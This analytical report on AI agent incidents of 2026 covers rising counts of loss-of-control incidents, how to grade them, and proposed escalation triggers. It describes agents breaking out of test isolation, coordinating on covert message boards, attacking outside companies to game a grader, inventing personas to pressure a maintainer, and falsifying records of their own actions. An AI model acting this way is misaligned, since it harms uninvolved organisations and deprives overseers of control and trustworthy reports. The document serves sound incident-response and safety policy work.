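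Use of agents has grown. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant to operate in unconstrained environments. They add that Muse, the agent system Meta released in September, quickly passed four million users. Muse came too late to affect the July count, but it could raise the autumn counts even if agents misbehaved somewhat less often. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, may have raised earlier counts in the same way.

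Publicity is another possible explanation for the rise. According to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had broken out of a security test. The observatory tries to exclude such tests, so the disclosure itself should have added little to the count, but it may have prompted ordinary users to post about their own agents. In September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) complained of months of talk about "rogue" agents. The word, which Techdirt considers clickbait, is also one of the observatory's search terms.

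The disclosure's timing limits how much of the rise it can explain. If incidents had continued at June's rate for the first 20 days of July, there would have been about 105 before OpenAI's disclosure. The other 200 would then have come in 11 days, at about 18 a day, more than three times June's rate. The observatory's daily counts could show whether the rise began after 21 July, which would suggest publicity, or early in the month, which would need another cause.

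In the earlier rise, reported incidents grew much faster than discussion in other posts, which is good evidence that publicity was not the whole explanation. It is not conclusive, because users who have read about misbehaving agents may learn to save the transcript, and a post without one should score 0. The share of posts that qualify could therefore rise even if agents behaved as before.

These explanations call for different responses. If agents have become less obedient, somebody needs to find the model or update responsible. If people are simply using more agents, no model has become worse, but the harm has still grown, just as a city whose population doubles needs more hospital beds even if the disease rate stays the same. The rise would be a false alarm only if publicity caused all of it.

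### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful figure would be incidents per agent-hour for each model. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate this, because public posts do not show how many interactions passed without trouble. Developers know how long their agents run. If they published even a monthly index of agent-hours, without the commercially sensitive totals, the observatory could correct its series for growth in use.

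Using developers' logs would also avoid relying on what users choose to post. The logs probably contain far more incidents than the public record does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. An episode under examination is not yet an incident, so this number can't be compared directly with the observatory's 1,664. Logs are also biased, because a developer that improves its monitoring will find more incidents. Many people run openly available models on their own computers, where no developer sees the logs. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting partly for that reason.

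Changes in the share of incidents that are serious can be assessed without knowing how many people use AI agents. If twice as many people use the same agents, minor and serious incidents should both double, and the serious share should stay the same. The News International reports that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe signs of deception and of conflict with users' intentions. This is the best available evidence that the rise reflects more than increased use, but it is fairly weak. About 4 percent of the incidents in the founding paper scored 7 or more. At that rate, about 13 of July's 306 incidents would score that high, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. The observatory would need to find more than 20 to show a clear change in a single month.

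The main score also combines how serious the behaviour is with how good the evidence is, so better screenshots can raise it. The scoring model separately rates harm, from none to catastrophic. The share of incidents that required unusual effort to repair would measure danger better than the share with high scores.

### The OECD and MIT trackers

Other trackers can't confirm or refute the rise, because they count different things. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents and hazards in news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Each event becomes one entry, however many failures it involves.

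This affects the 2026 figures. The monitor filed all of the observatory's July incidents as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Another entry, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), covers unauthorised activity by models from four companies. The July entry's automatic label lists injury to people among the harms, although the observatory's researchers told the press that most incidents had caused no significant harm.

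The OECD notes that incidents in the monitor have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it is a weak measure of safety because it would also fall if product launches multiplied while incidents rose more slowly.

MIT's tracker starts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports. A language model sorts the database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity across 13 categories of harm. The tracker is therefore better than the observatory for comparing kinds of harm, but it covers only the cases the database has collected. Tools that generate video, voices or images account for about half of recent reported incidents, and a growing share involve fraud and manipulation. Most of these incidents involve people misusing AI, so a large rise in disobedient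 agents could go unnoticed among them.

The database also records far fewer incidents than the observatory. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incidents of every kind from May to July 2026, while the observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the database. They attribute this to journalists' preference for dramatic stories with human victims, which means that an agent secretly editing a configuration file rarely makes the news.

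### The case for acting on the counts

The observatory's researchers think the evidence is already strong enough to act on. They argue that current harms are mostly small because agents have mostly worked with code and data, where people can often restore what was lost. An agent that ignored instructions in the same way while controlling a power grid or moving large sums of money would be far more dangerous. They therefore think the incidents are worth tracking, as aviation authorities track near misses. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) quotes Tommy Shaffer Shane on whether loss-of-control incidents are happening outside the laboratory: "there is evidence that they already are."

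Some genuine incidents are enough to support that claim, and the founding paper documents several well. They are also enough to support the observatory's call for companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, because disclosure would supply the missing denominators. Its proposal for emergency powers to restrict AI services needs stronger evidence. The researchers caution that posts on X give only a partial picture. They also think substantial under-reporting is likely. That would make the true number higher by an unknown amount, but it would not show whether the rate is rising.

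The founding paper compares the method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A cluster of reports there is a reason to investigate a drug, even though many of the reports turn out to be unrelated to it. July's count can likewise justify an investigation. As an invented example, suppose that reading all 306 reports closely and asking developers for matching logs would cost £50,000, and that finding a dangerous fault a month sooner would avoid a loss of £5 million. Under the cost-loss rule, an inquiry would be worthwhile if the chance of such a fault exceeded 1 percent.

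Such an inquiry has to start quickly to be useful. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues criticise news-based databases for taking weeks or months to record an incident, and suggest that posts on X could alert officials within minutes. The July total was made public at the end of August. The observatory may have told the AI Security Institute sooner, but a monthly total that arrives four weeks late would be little use against a fault that spreads in days.

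## Grading the AI agent incidents of summer 2026

The few AI incidents that most worried governments in the summer of 2026 happened during security tests rather than in ordinary use. Developers test how well a model can attack computers by asking an agent to retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag", from a practice target. In several tests, agents attacked real organisations that had no part in the exercise.

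### What the agents did

The largest case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work alone and offline. In May they began leaving one another messages in a software store on OpenAI's internal network, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. Their activity knocked out the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which deleted the messages, and resumed its tests. The agents soon set up a new message board. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

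METR, an AI evaluation group, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had done it, so they attacked Hugging Face to find clues about the grader. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack didn't help them.

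OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier, because one of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know the message board existed. As at WHO in the spring of 2014, some people had the evidence and those in charge did not act on it, so a lower alert threshold would have helped less than a reliable way to pass warnings upwards. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm came three days later, when the agents were gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters.

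The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. One incident accounted for four of the six runs, in which Claude attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. In September Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing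 else as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

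Less is public about the incidents at Meta and Google. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed an incident. Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that Meta learned of it from a testing partner. The Indian Express described Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). More OpenAI cases came to light. Techdirt reported that agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as another message board and imitated one of its administrators, and that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it.

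### One in 23,500 or one in 12

Anthropic's review and AISI's give very different base rates. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten runs, or about one in 12. Only one of those ten was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, so the other nine must have been among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about one in five.

The rates differ mainly because they cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have been able to get online, whether or not it had a working connection or any reason to use one. AISI's agents all had internet access, and some had instructions that wrongly suggested the task couldn't be done by legitimate means.

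If an unauthorised attack caused a loss of $1 million, a precaution certain to prevent it would be worth up to $43 a run at Anthropic's rate and $82,000 a run at AISI's. The $43 figure suits a developer deciding whether to check the network settings of every test, and the $82,000 figure suits one deciding whether to have someone watch a hard test with an open connection. With this hypothetical loss, the precautions that these companies skipped look cheap at either rate.

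### IST's indicators and levels

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, had published a warning scale for such events five months earlier. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. Analysts list in advance the behaviours, called indicators, that would signal a danger, and then record each documented case of one as an indication.

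| Indicator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Scheming** | Covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply |
| **Manipulation** | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control |
| **Deception** | Systematically creating false beliefs, including by omission |
| **Self-preserving behaviour** | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| **Unauthorised resource acquisition** | Obtaining access, data or other resources beyond set limits |
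| **Goal misgeneralisation** | Competently pursuing the wrong objective in a new situation |
| **Model and behaviour drift** | Gradually losing good behaviour over time in use |

The scale has six levels. "Production" in IST's text means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| **0, baseline** | No indications anywhere, even in research |
| **1, low** | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
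| **2, medium** | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; behaviour still sporadic |
| **3, high** | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| **4, severe** | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
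| **5, emergency** | Control has broken down and harm is occurring at scale; systems have pursued misaligned objectives on their own, with cascading effects |

In February, Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues did not say what the level was, but they wrote that all seven indicators had already appeared in production as well as in research. By their evidence, the level was at least 2 before the summer began.

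### Was Level 2 right?

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) graded the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2. It gave this grade because the behaviour had moved from tests to real systems and all the cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

IST's own mapping suggests higher grades. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, adding goal misgeneralisation, and three in the AISI case, adding deception and manipulation. The Level 3 criteria include two indicators in the same system, and the Level 4 criteria include three in a single case. The table compares the Level 4 criteria with what was public on 6 August.

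| Condition for Level 4 | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **Widespread production incidents** | A handful of cases, all of which began in tests | No |
| **Three or more indicators in one case** | The AISI case, by IST's count | Yes |
| **Strategic concealment** | The agent in the AISI case disguised its earlier activity | Yes |
| **Measurable harm** | Intrusions at several companies, and malicious code run on 15 systems | Yes, though small |
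| **Undermining safety mechanisms** | OpenAI's agents got round the controls that isolated them | Arguably |

The incidents' grade depends on how one reads the "and/or" that IST put between the conditions at every level from 1 to 5. If any one condition is enough, the incidents reach Level 4 and, on a loose reading, Level 5, because OpenAI's agents acted on their own across several connected companies. If every condition is necessary, they do not reach Level 4. A reader who wanted to play down the incidents could even argue for Level 1, since its text covers behaviour that appears during adversarial testing.

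IST's August post graded the incidents themselves, although IST might answer that the scale describes the general state of AI, not the worst case. The scale mixes facts about a single case, such as the number of indicators, with facts about the world, such as how widespread such cases are. Cyber agencies keep separate scales for general threats and single incidents partly to avoid this confusion.

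One way to remove the ambiguity is to choose the highest level at which every condition holds, which gives Level 3. IST had accepted that the incidents counted as production and had found a consistent pattern across two developers. The Hugging Face case had two indicators. The behaviour had also become more sophisticated, since according to IST, OpenAI had reported that earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle. The weakest part of this argument is that all the incidents came from one kind of use, cybersecurity testing. Even so, Level 3 fits what IST knew on 6 August better than Level 2 does.

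The evidence then grew stronger. METR reported on 26 August that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. Anthropic's fourth incident and Google's case followed in September. IST does not appear to have announced a different level since. On 3 December Verma (2026), who helped design the scale, argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

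The scale attaches no actions to its levels, so the choice between Level 2 and Level 3 had little practical effect. IST intended the levels to guide a proportionate response but left the specific measures to later publications. The scale also has no rule for when to lower the level. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any indicator, even in research, so the scale is as unlikely to return to Level 0 as the Homeland Security system was to drop to green.

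### The argument over "rogue"

Many commentators objected to calling the agents rogue. Techdirt calls the word a misleading anthropomorphism. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who said that Anthropic's agents were "doing exactly what human beings told them to do". In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert argues that people built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the usual controls and underestimated the model, and that nothing in the result shows that the model wanted to escape. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, is also sceptical of the popular account.

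These critics are right about who was responsible. In every incident it examined, IST found that some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a path to the internet. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Calling an agent rogue can make a company look like a victim even when its own lapses allowed the incident.

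But an agent can count as rogue just by going beyond set limits without being told to, and the Hugging Face attack clearly meets that definition. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents offline, and one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning. The Anthropic cases fit this definition less well because Claude's instructions were to break into a target. They set no limits on where to look and wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

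In July Anthropic agreed with the critics, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had not learned bad behaviour. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had been reckless about harm.

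AISI reported a similar result in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Poor test design therefore doesn't explain why the agents kept attacking real systems, although it does explain how they reached them.

How alarmed to be depends on whether containment can keep up with more capable agents, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's newer models persisted where older ones had given up, and they defeated controls that OpenAI had considered adequate. But newer Claude models behaved better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the experiment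 can't show what they would do to a real company.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a middle position. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also agree with AI safety researchers that controlling future agents is an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect better controls to help more than trying to train bad behaviour out of models. They concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

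They are optimistic partly because, they argue, the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding their tracks. That fits Hugging Face, which caught the intruders within days, but it fits Anthropic's cases less well. The earliest of the first three dated from April and came to light in July, and the January incident did not come to light until August. Two of the victims learned of the attacks only because Anthropic told them, so early warning of this kind depends on someone looking for incidents.

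Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier" because he thinks safety work is falling behind. His company's September report supports the view that safety work is falling behind. Pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Slower development would give researchers time to catch up.

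The summer's incidents are weaker evidence for slowing down as the remedy, because working isolation would have prevented most of them at a tiny fraction of the cost of a slowdown. The case for slowing down rests on a forecast that future agents will defeat controls that work today. If the loss would be catastrophic, even a low probability could justify a large cost under the cost-loss rule. But the incidents do not show what that probability is, and Amodei's opponents can reasonably ask for cheaper measures first.

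### What has happened and what has not

"Escape", like "rogue", is a loose term. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four types of event: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He writes that the first two have happened and the other two remain hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, as human criminals do every day. Only OpenAI's agents, in the Hugging Face case, also broke out of their own confinement, by exploiting weaknesses in the systems that isolated them. Anthropic's agents used a connection that somebody had left open, and AISI's had permission to be online. Headlines about models escaping the laboratory therefore describe the Hugging Face case fairly well but the other two badly.

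A full escape usually means that a model copies itself to computers its developer does not control and keeps running there. No such case is known. Anthropic states that none of its models in the July incidents tried to copy itself out, and METR found that the Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. Infiltration would mean an AI system working against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. The closest case so far is the week that OpenAI's agents spent attacking the company's internal network before an alert exposed them, but they were still trying to pass a test and showed no sign of having a plan of their own.

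### Compared with 2009 and 2014

WHO officials had to weigh spread, severity and growth. Influenza was widespread in June 2009 but mild for most patients. In June 2014, Ebola was deadly and the outbreak was growing quickly, although it was confined to three countries.

The AI incidents were limited in spread, though their full extent is uncertain because most of the known cases were found only when someone searched old records. Agents from four developers had broken into real systems by September, but few victims are known so far, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar attacks outside tests. Users report hundreds of smaller incidents each month, but these involve agents disobeying in ordinary use rather than widespread break-ins.

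Known harm was also small. It included stolen credentials and some private data, deleted records, and the cost of investigation and cleanup. But these outcomes are a poor guide to severity, as were the early influenza figures from Mexico. An agent that can gain administrator access to several groups of servers at a technology company could do far more damage at a hospital or water utility. AISI notes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a person being careful.

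The incidents differ from an epidemic most in how they grow. A virus produces new cases by itself, but only agents that OpenAI had started, on computers it was paying for, could join the message board. Participation still grew quickly, with more than 50 agents taking part within a few hours, and agents passed goals as well as information to one another. OpenAI could end the activity by stopping the runs, whereas health authorities have no equivalent way to end an epidemic.

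A full escape would remove that limit. If escaped copies doubled every day, one copy would become about 1,000 in ten days. If authorities needed those ten days to organise a response that could shut down at most 500 copies, the lead-time rule for Ebola would put the alert threshold at about half a copy. An alert that waited for the first confirmed escape would therefore be too late.

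## Proposed triggers for escalating rogue AI activity

IST attached no actions to its warning levels. Other researchers have started from the action and worked back to the events that should trigger it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) consider when an AI incident needs an international response, and they allow three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments have to coordinate across borders. "Alert" means they should share information or help a country that can't cope alone. "Discard" means no international response is necessary, though national authorities may still have much to do.

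### Eight gates

Assessors take each incident through eight criteria in a fixed order.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Causation** | Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure are the assessors? | If not, discard |
| **2. Scope** | Does existing law exclude it, for example as military use? | If so, discard |
| **3. Immediate escalation** | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once |
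| **4. Pattern** | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
| **5. Harm** | Has a recognised type of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Counts towards escalation |
| **6. Spread** | Does containing it require other countries? | Escalate if the harm is severe, otherwise alert |
| **7. Irreversibility** | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts towards escalation |
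| **8. Near miss** | Did a narrow escape expose a weakness that others share? | If so, alert |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The events in criterion 3 are pre-harm triggers, which lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues think such triggers make sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a developer may discover that its weights have leaked but be unable to see what the thief does with them.

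This criterion is modeled on the International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. But notification is a minor step. WHO then assesses the event, and the Director-General decides separately whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. Criterion 3 leads directly to the highest outcome, so a mistake there is far more serious than an unnecessary notification to WHO.

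The team chose these eight dimensions from 27 candidates. It left out intent because investigators can rarely establish it in time and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. An assessor therefore has to find out what an agent did and who instructed it, but not whether it wanted to escape. This avoids much of the argument over whether the agents of summer 2026 were really "rogue".

### Ten test incidents

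Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents. For each, they worked out whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which gate, and based on what evidence available at the time.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **Escalate (5)** | State-backed hackers using Claude for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda sites that fed false claims into AI training data |
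| **Alert (2)** | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; the coding agent that attacked a volunteer maintainer |
| **Discard (3)** | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Only the coding agent, whose code matplotlib had rejected, was a case of rogue AI activity. Nobody had identified its operator or the model behind it. An alert seems about right for an event with one victim and little lasting damage.

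The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the result depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If it covers any agents that evade their developer's limits, the attack meets criterion 3 and governments should have escalated at once. If it covers only agents that the developer cannot stop, the attack does not meet criterion 3, because OpenAI could end the runs. In that case, the attack would probably have led to an alert, since the known harm was well short of severe.

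Two of the five escalations are also less well supported than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated once assessors judged the combined severity of many small harms, and that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the written scale. The assessors evidently relied on their own judgement of severity, and others might have judged differently.

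The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the gates. Help with a chemical or biological weapon is supposed to lead to escalation without waiting for harm, but the case was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Rogue agents could cause the same problem, since a company under attack may not know for days whether the intruder is a person or an agent, and a strict first gate would delay the alarm until it found out. Assessors could avoid this by letting a suspected case through criterion 1 with a low confidence rating whenever it might meet criterion 3.

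### Four causes of missed alarms

Gomez and colleagues also examine existing law, mainly the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models. They describe four features that lead to missed alarms.

Some existing rules for reporting AI incidents rely mainly on confirmed harm as the trigger. Under California's SB 53, a leak of model weights is reportable only if it causes death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls.

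Judging incidents one at a time hides harms that accumulate. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, though no single image would have counted as severe. In the break-ins of summer 2026, each company's case could pass for a configuration mistake, but together the cases showed that agents from four developers had attacked outsiders. EU rules for the financial sector, known as DORA, already require firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

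Some legal thresholds, such as the AI Act's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", are impossible to test quickly. To apply that one, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each, and find some sign of infringement in its own data. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, are easy to check but so high that most serious incidents fall below them. DORA's thresholds are in between, and include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or losses above €100,000.

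The last feature is treating a continuing condition as a single event. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start date and no single incident to report, so a rule that requires a discrete event would never trigger an escalation. If the rule instead escalated whenever the harm was present, the alert would stay on permanently.

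### A trigger on abnormal change

For such conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally. Banks handle fraud this way. They expect some losses every month, set a tolerance, and escalate when losses exceed it.

Minor disobedience by AI agents is now ongoing too, with hundreds of reports a month. A trigger on rate would respond to a jump in the monthly count, and a trigger on severity would respond to a larger share of incidents that take real effort to repair. A trigger on distribution would respond to a change in where incidents happen, since the danger can grow while the total stays level. For example, if agents that used to delete files in hobby projects started deleting them at hospitals instead, the monthly count would not change.

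The method's weak point is that it needs a baseline. Gomez and colleagues concede that too few incidents have been recorded to establish one, and that developers hold most of the data. The observatory's short series has the same problem, since its July figure looks extraordinary or ordinary depending on which earlier months it is compared with. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing on provisional definitions now and improving them with use, which seems better than waiting for good data that nobody is yet required to supply.

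### The missing test for false alarms

The ten incidents test the criteria for missed alarms, since all of them were serious enough to attract attention and none was the kind of harmless oddity that fills an incident database. Gomez and colleagues warn that a trigger that is always satisfied becomes meaningless, but they didn't measure how often their criteria would escalate trivial incidents.

Ten cases were too few to settle that anyway. Even if the team had correctly discarded ten harmless incidents, the true rate of false escalation could still have been as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Running the criteria over the observatory's first 698 incidents would be far more informative. If assessors found that none deserved escalation and the criteria escalated none, the rate would probably be below about 0.4 percent.

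Even a low false-alarm rate matters when there are many incidents. With 300 reports a month, wrongly escalating 1 percent would mean three needless rounds of international coordination every month, and officials would soon stop responding to alerts.

### The American practices of October 2026

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It contains ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to public reporting. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

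The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The definition excludes incidents caused primarily by an attacker, for instance one who hides commands in a web page. It is close to the meaning of rogue AI activity, and it would exclude the agent that a stranger talked into giving away cryptocurrency. In its press release, the NSA (2026) uses a narrower description, limited to actions with "real-world impacts". An agent that disabled its monitoring but affected nothing outside would meet the agencies' definition but perhaps not the press release's.

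*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that involved no hacking. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August.

A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes, but there can be too many to review. If one in 100 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed had an unintended working connection, someone applying the definition strictly would file about 1,400 near-miss reports, compared with six runs that ended in a break-in. One report for each faulty configuration would contain nearly all of the useful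 information.

The ninth practice is notifying the government, and Hoefer describes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The White House has separately said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put Emil Michael, an under-secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. But "immediately" does not specify when the reporting period starts. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that runs from detection would have shortened only the time between detection and notification, and most of the delay came before detection.

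Other rules set reporting deadlines of hours or days. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists a 24-hour deadline under SB 53 for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a 72-hour deadline under New York's RAISE Act for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

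The American agencies tell each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave "Incident Severity Scores" to future work. Until a common scale exists, one developer's level 2 may be another's level 4. China's guidelines for generative AI services already define four levels of incident severity, although Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules so far mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) promises further work on response guidelines and who is responsible for what.

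The practices give stronger guidance on how to end an incident. Organisations should keep the evidence, and verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) adds that executives should learn of the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart. OpenAI did nearly the opposite in July, when it deleted its agents' messages and restarted the tests.

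### Damage thresholds and response classes

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended escalation protocols, regular exercises and whistleblower protection, and also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting. The October practices cover some of this but don't specify when an incident becomes an emergency.

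One possible trigger is the financial loss an incident causes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, borrow thresholds from a 2011 US government risk assessment. That assessment counted a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event at $100 million in direct losses, and a cyberattack on data at $1 billion. The playbook uses the higher figure, about $1.4 billion after inflation, as the line between "deviation" and "bounded loss of control", which causes great damage but can still be contained. The playbook defines "strict loss of control" as human extinction.

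Stix and colleagues want clear definitions partly to prevent people from "crying wolf" over minor events. Their scale guards against that by classing every known incident of summer 2026 as a deviation, but this puts a deleted database in the same category as an attack by 700 agents. The 12 published scenarios that they could price ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so the scale was built for disasters far larger than any rogue AI incident so far. Damage also accumulates after the event that causes it, so it is more useful for classifying incidents than for triggering alerts.

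*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by the response they justify. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, for example by isolating a system. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, such as computing clusters or parts of the network. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

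The method also depends on the cause. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as automated systems escalating in response to one another. These should be easy to reset, like the trading halts that stock exchanges impose during a crash. Officials should respond to a system that actively resists control with deliberate steps, each requiring higher authorisation than the last.

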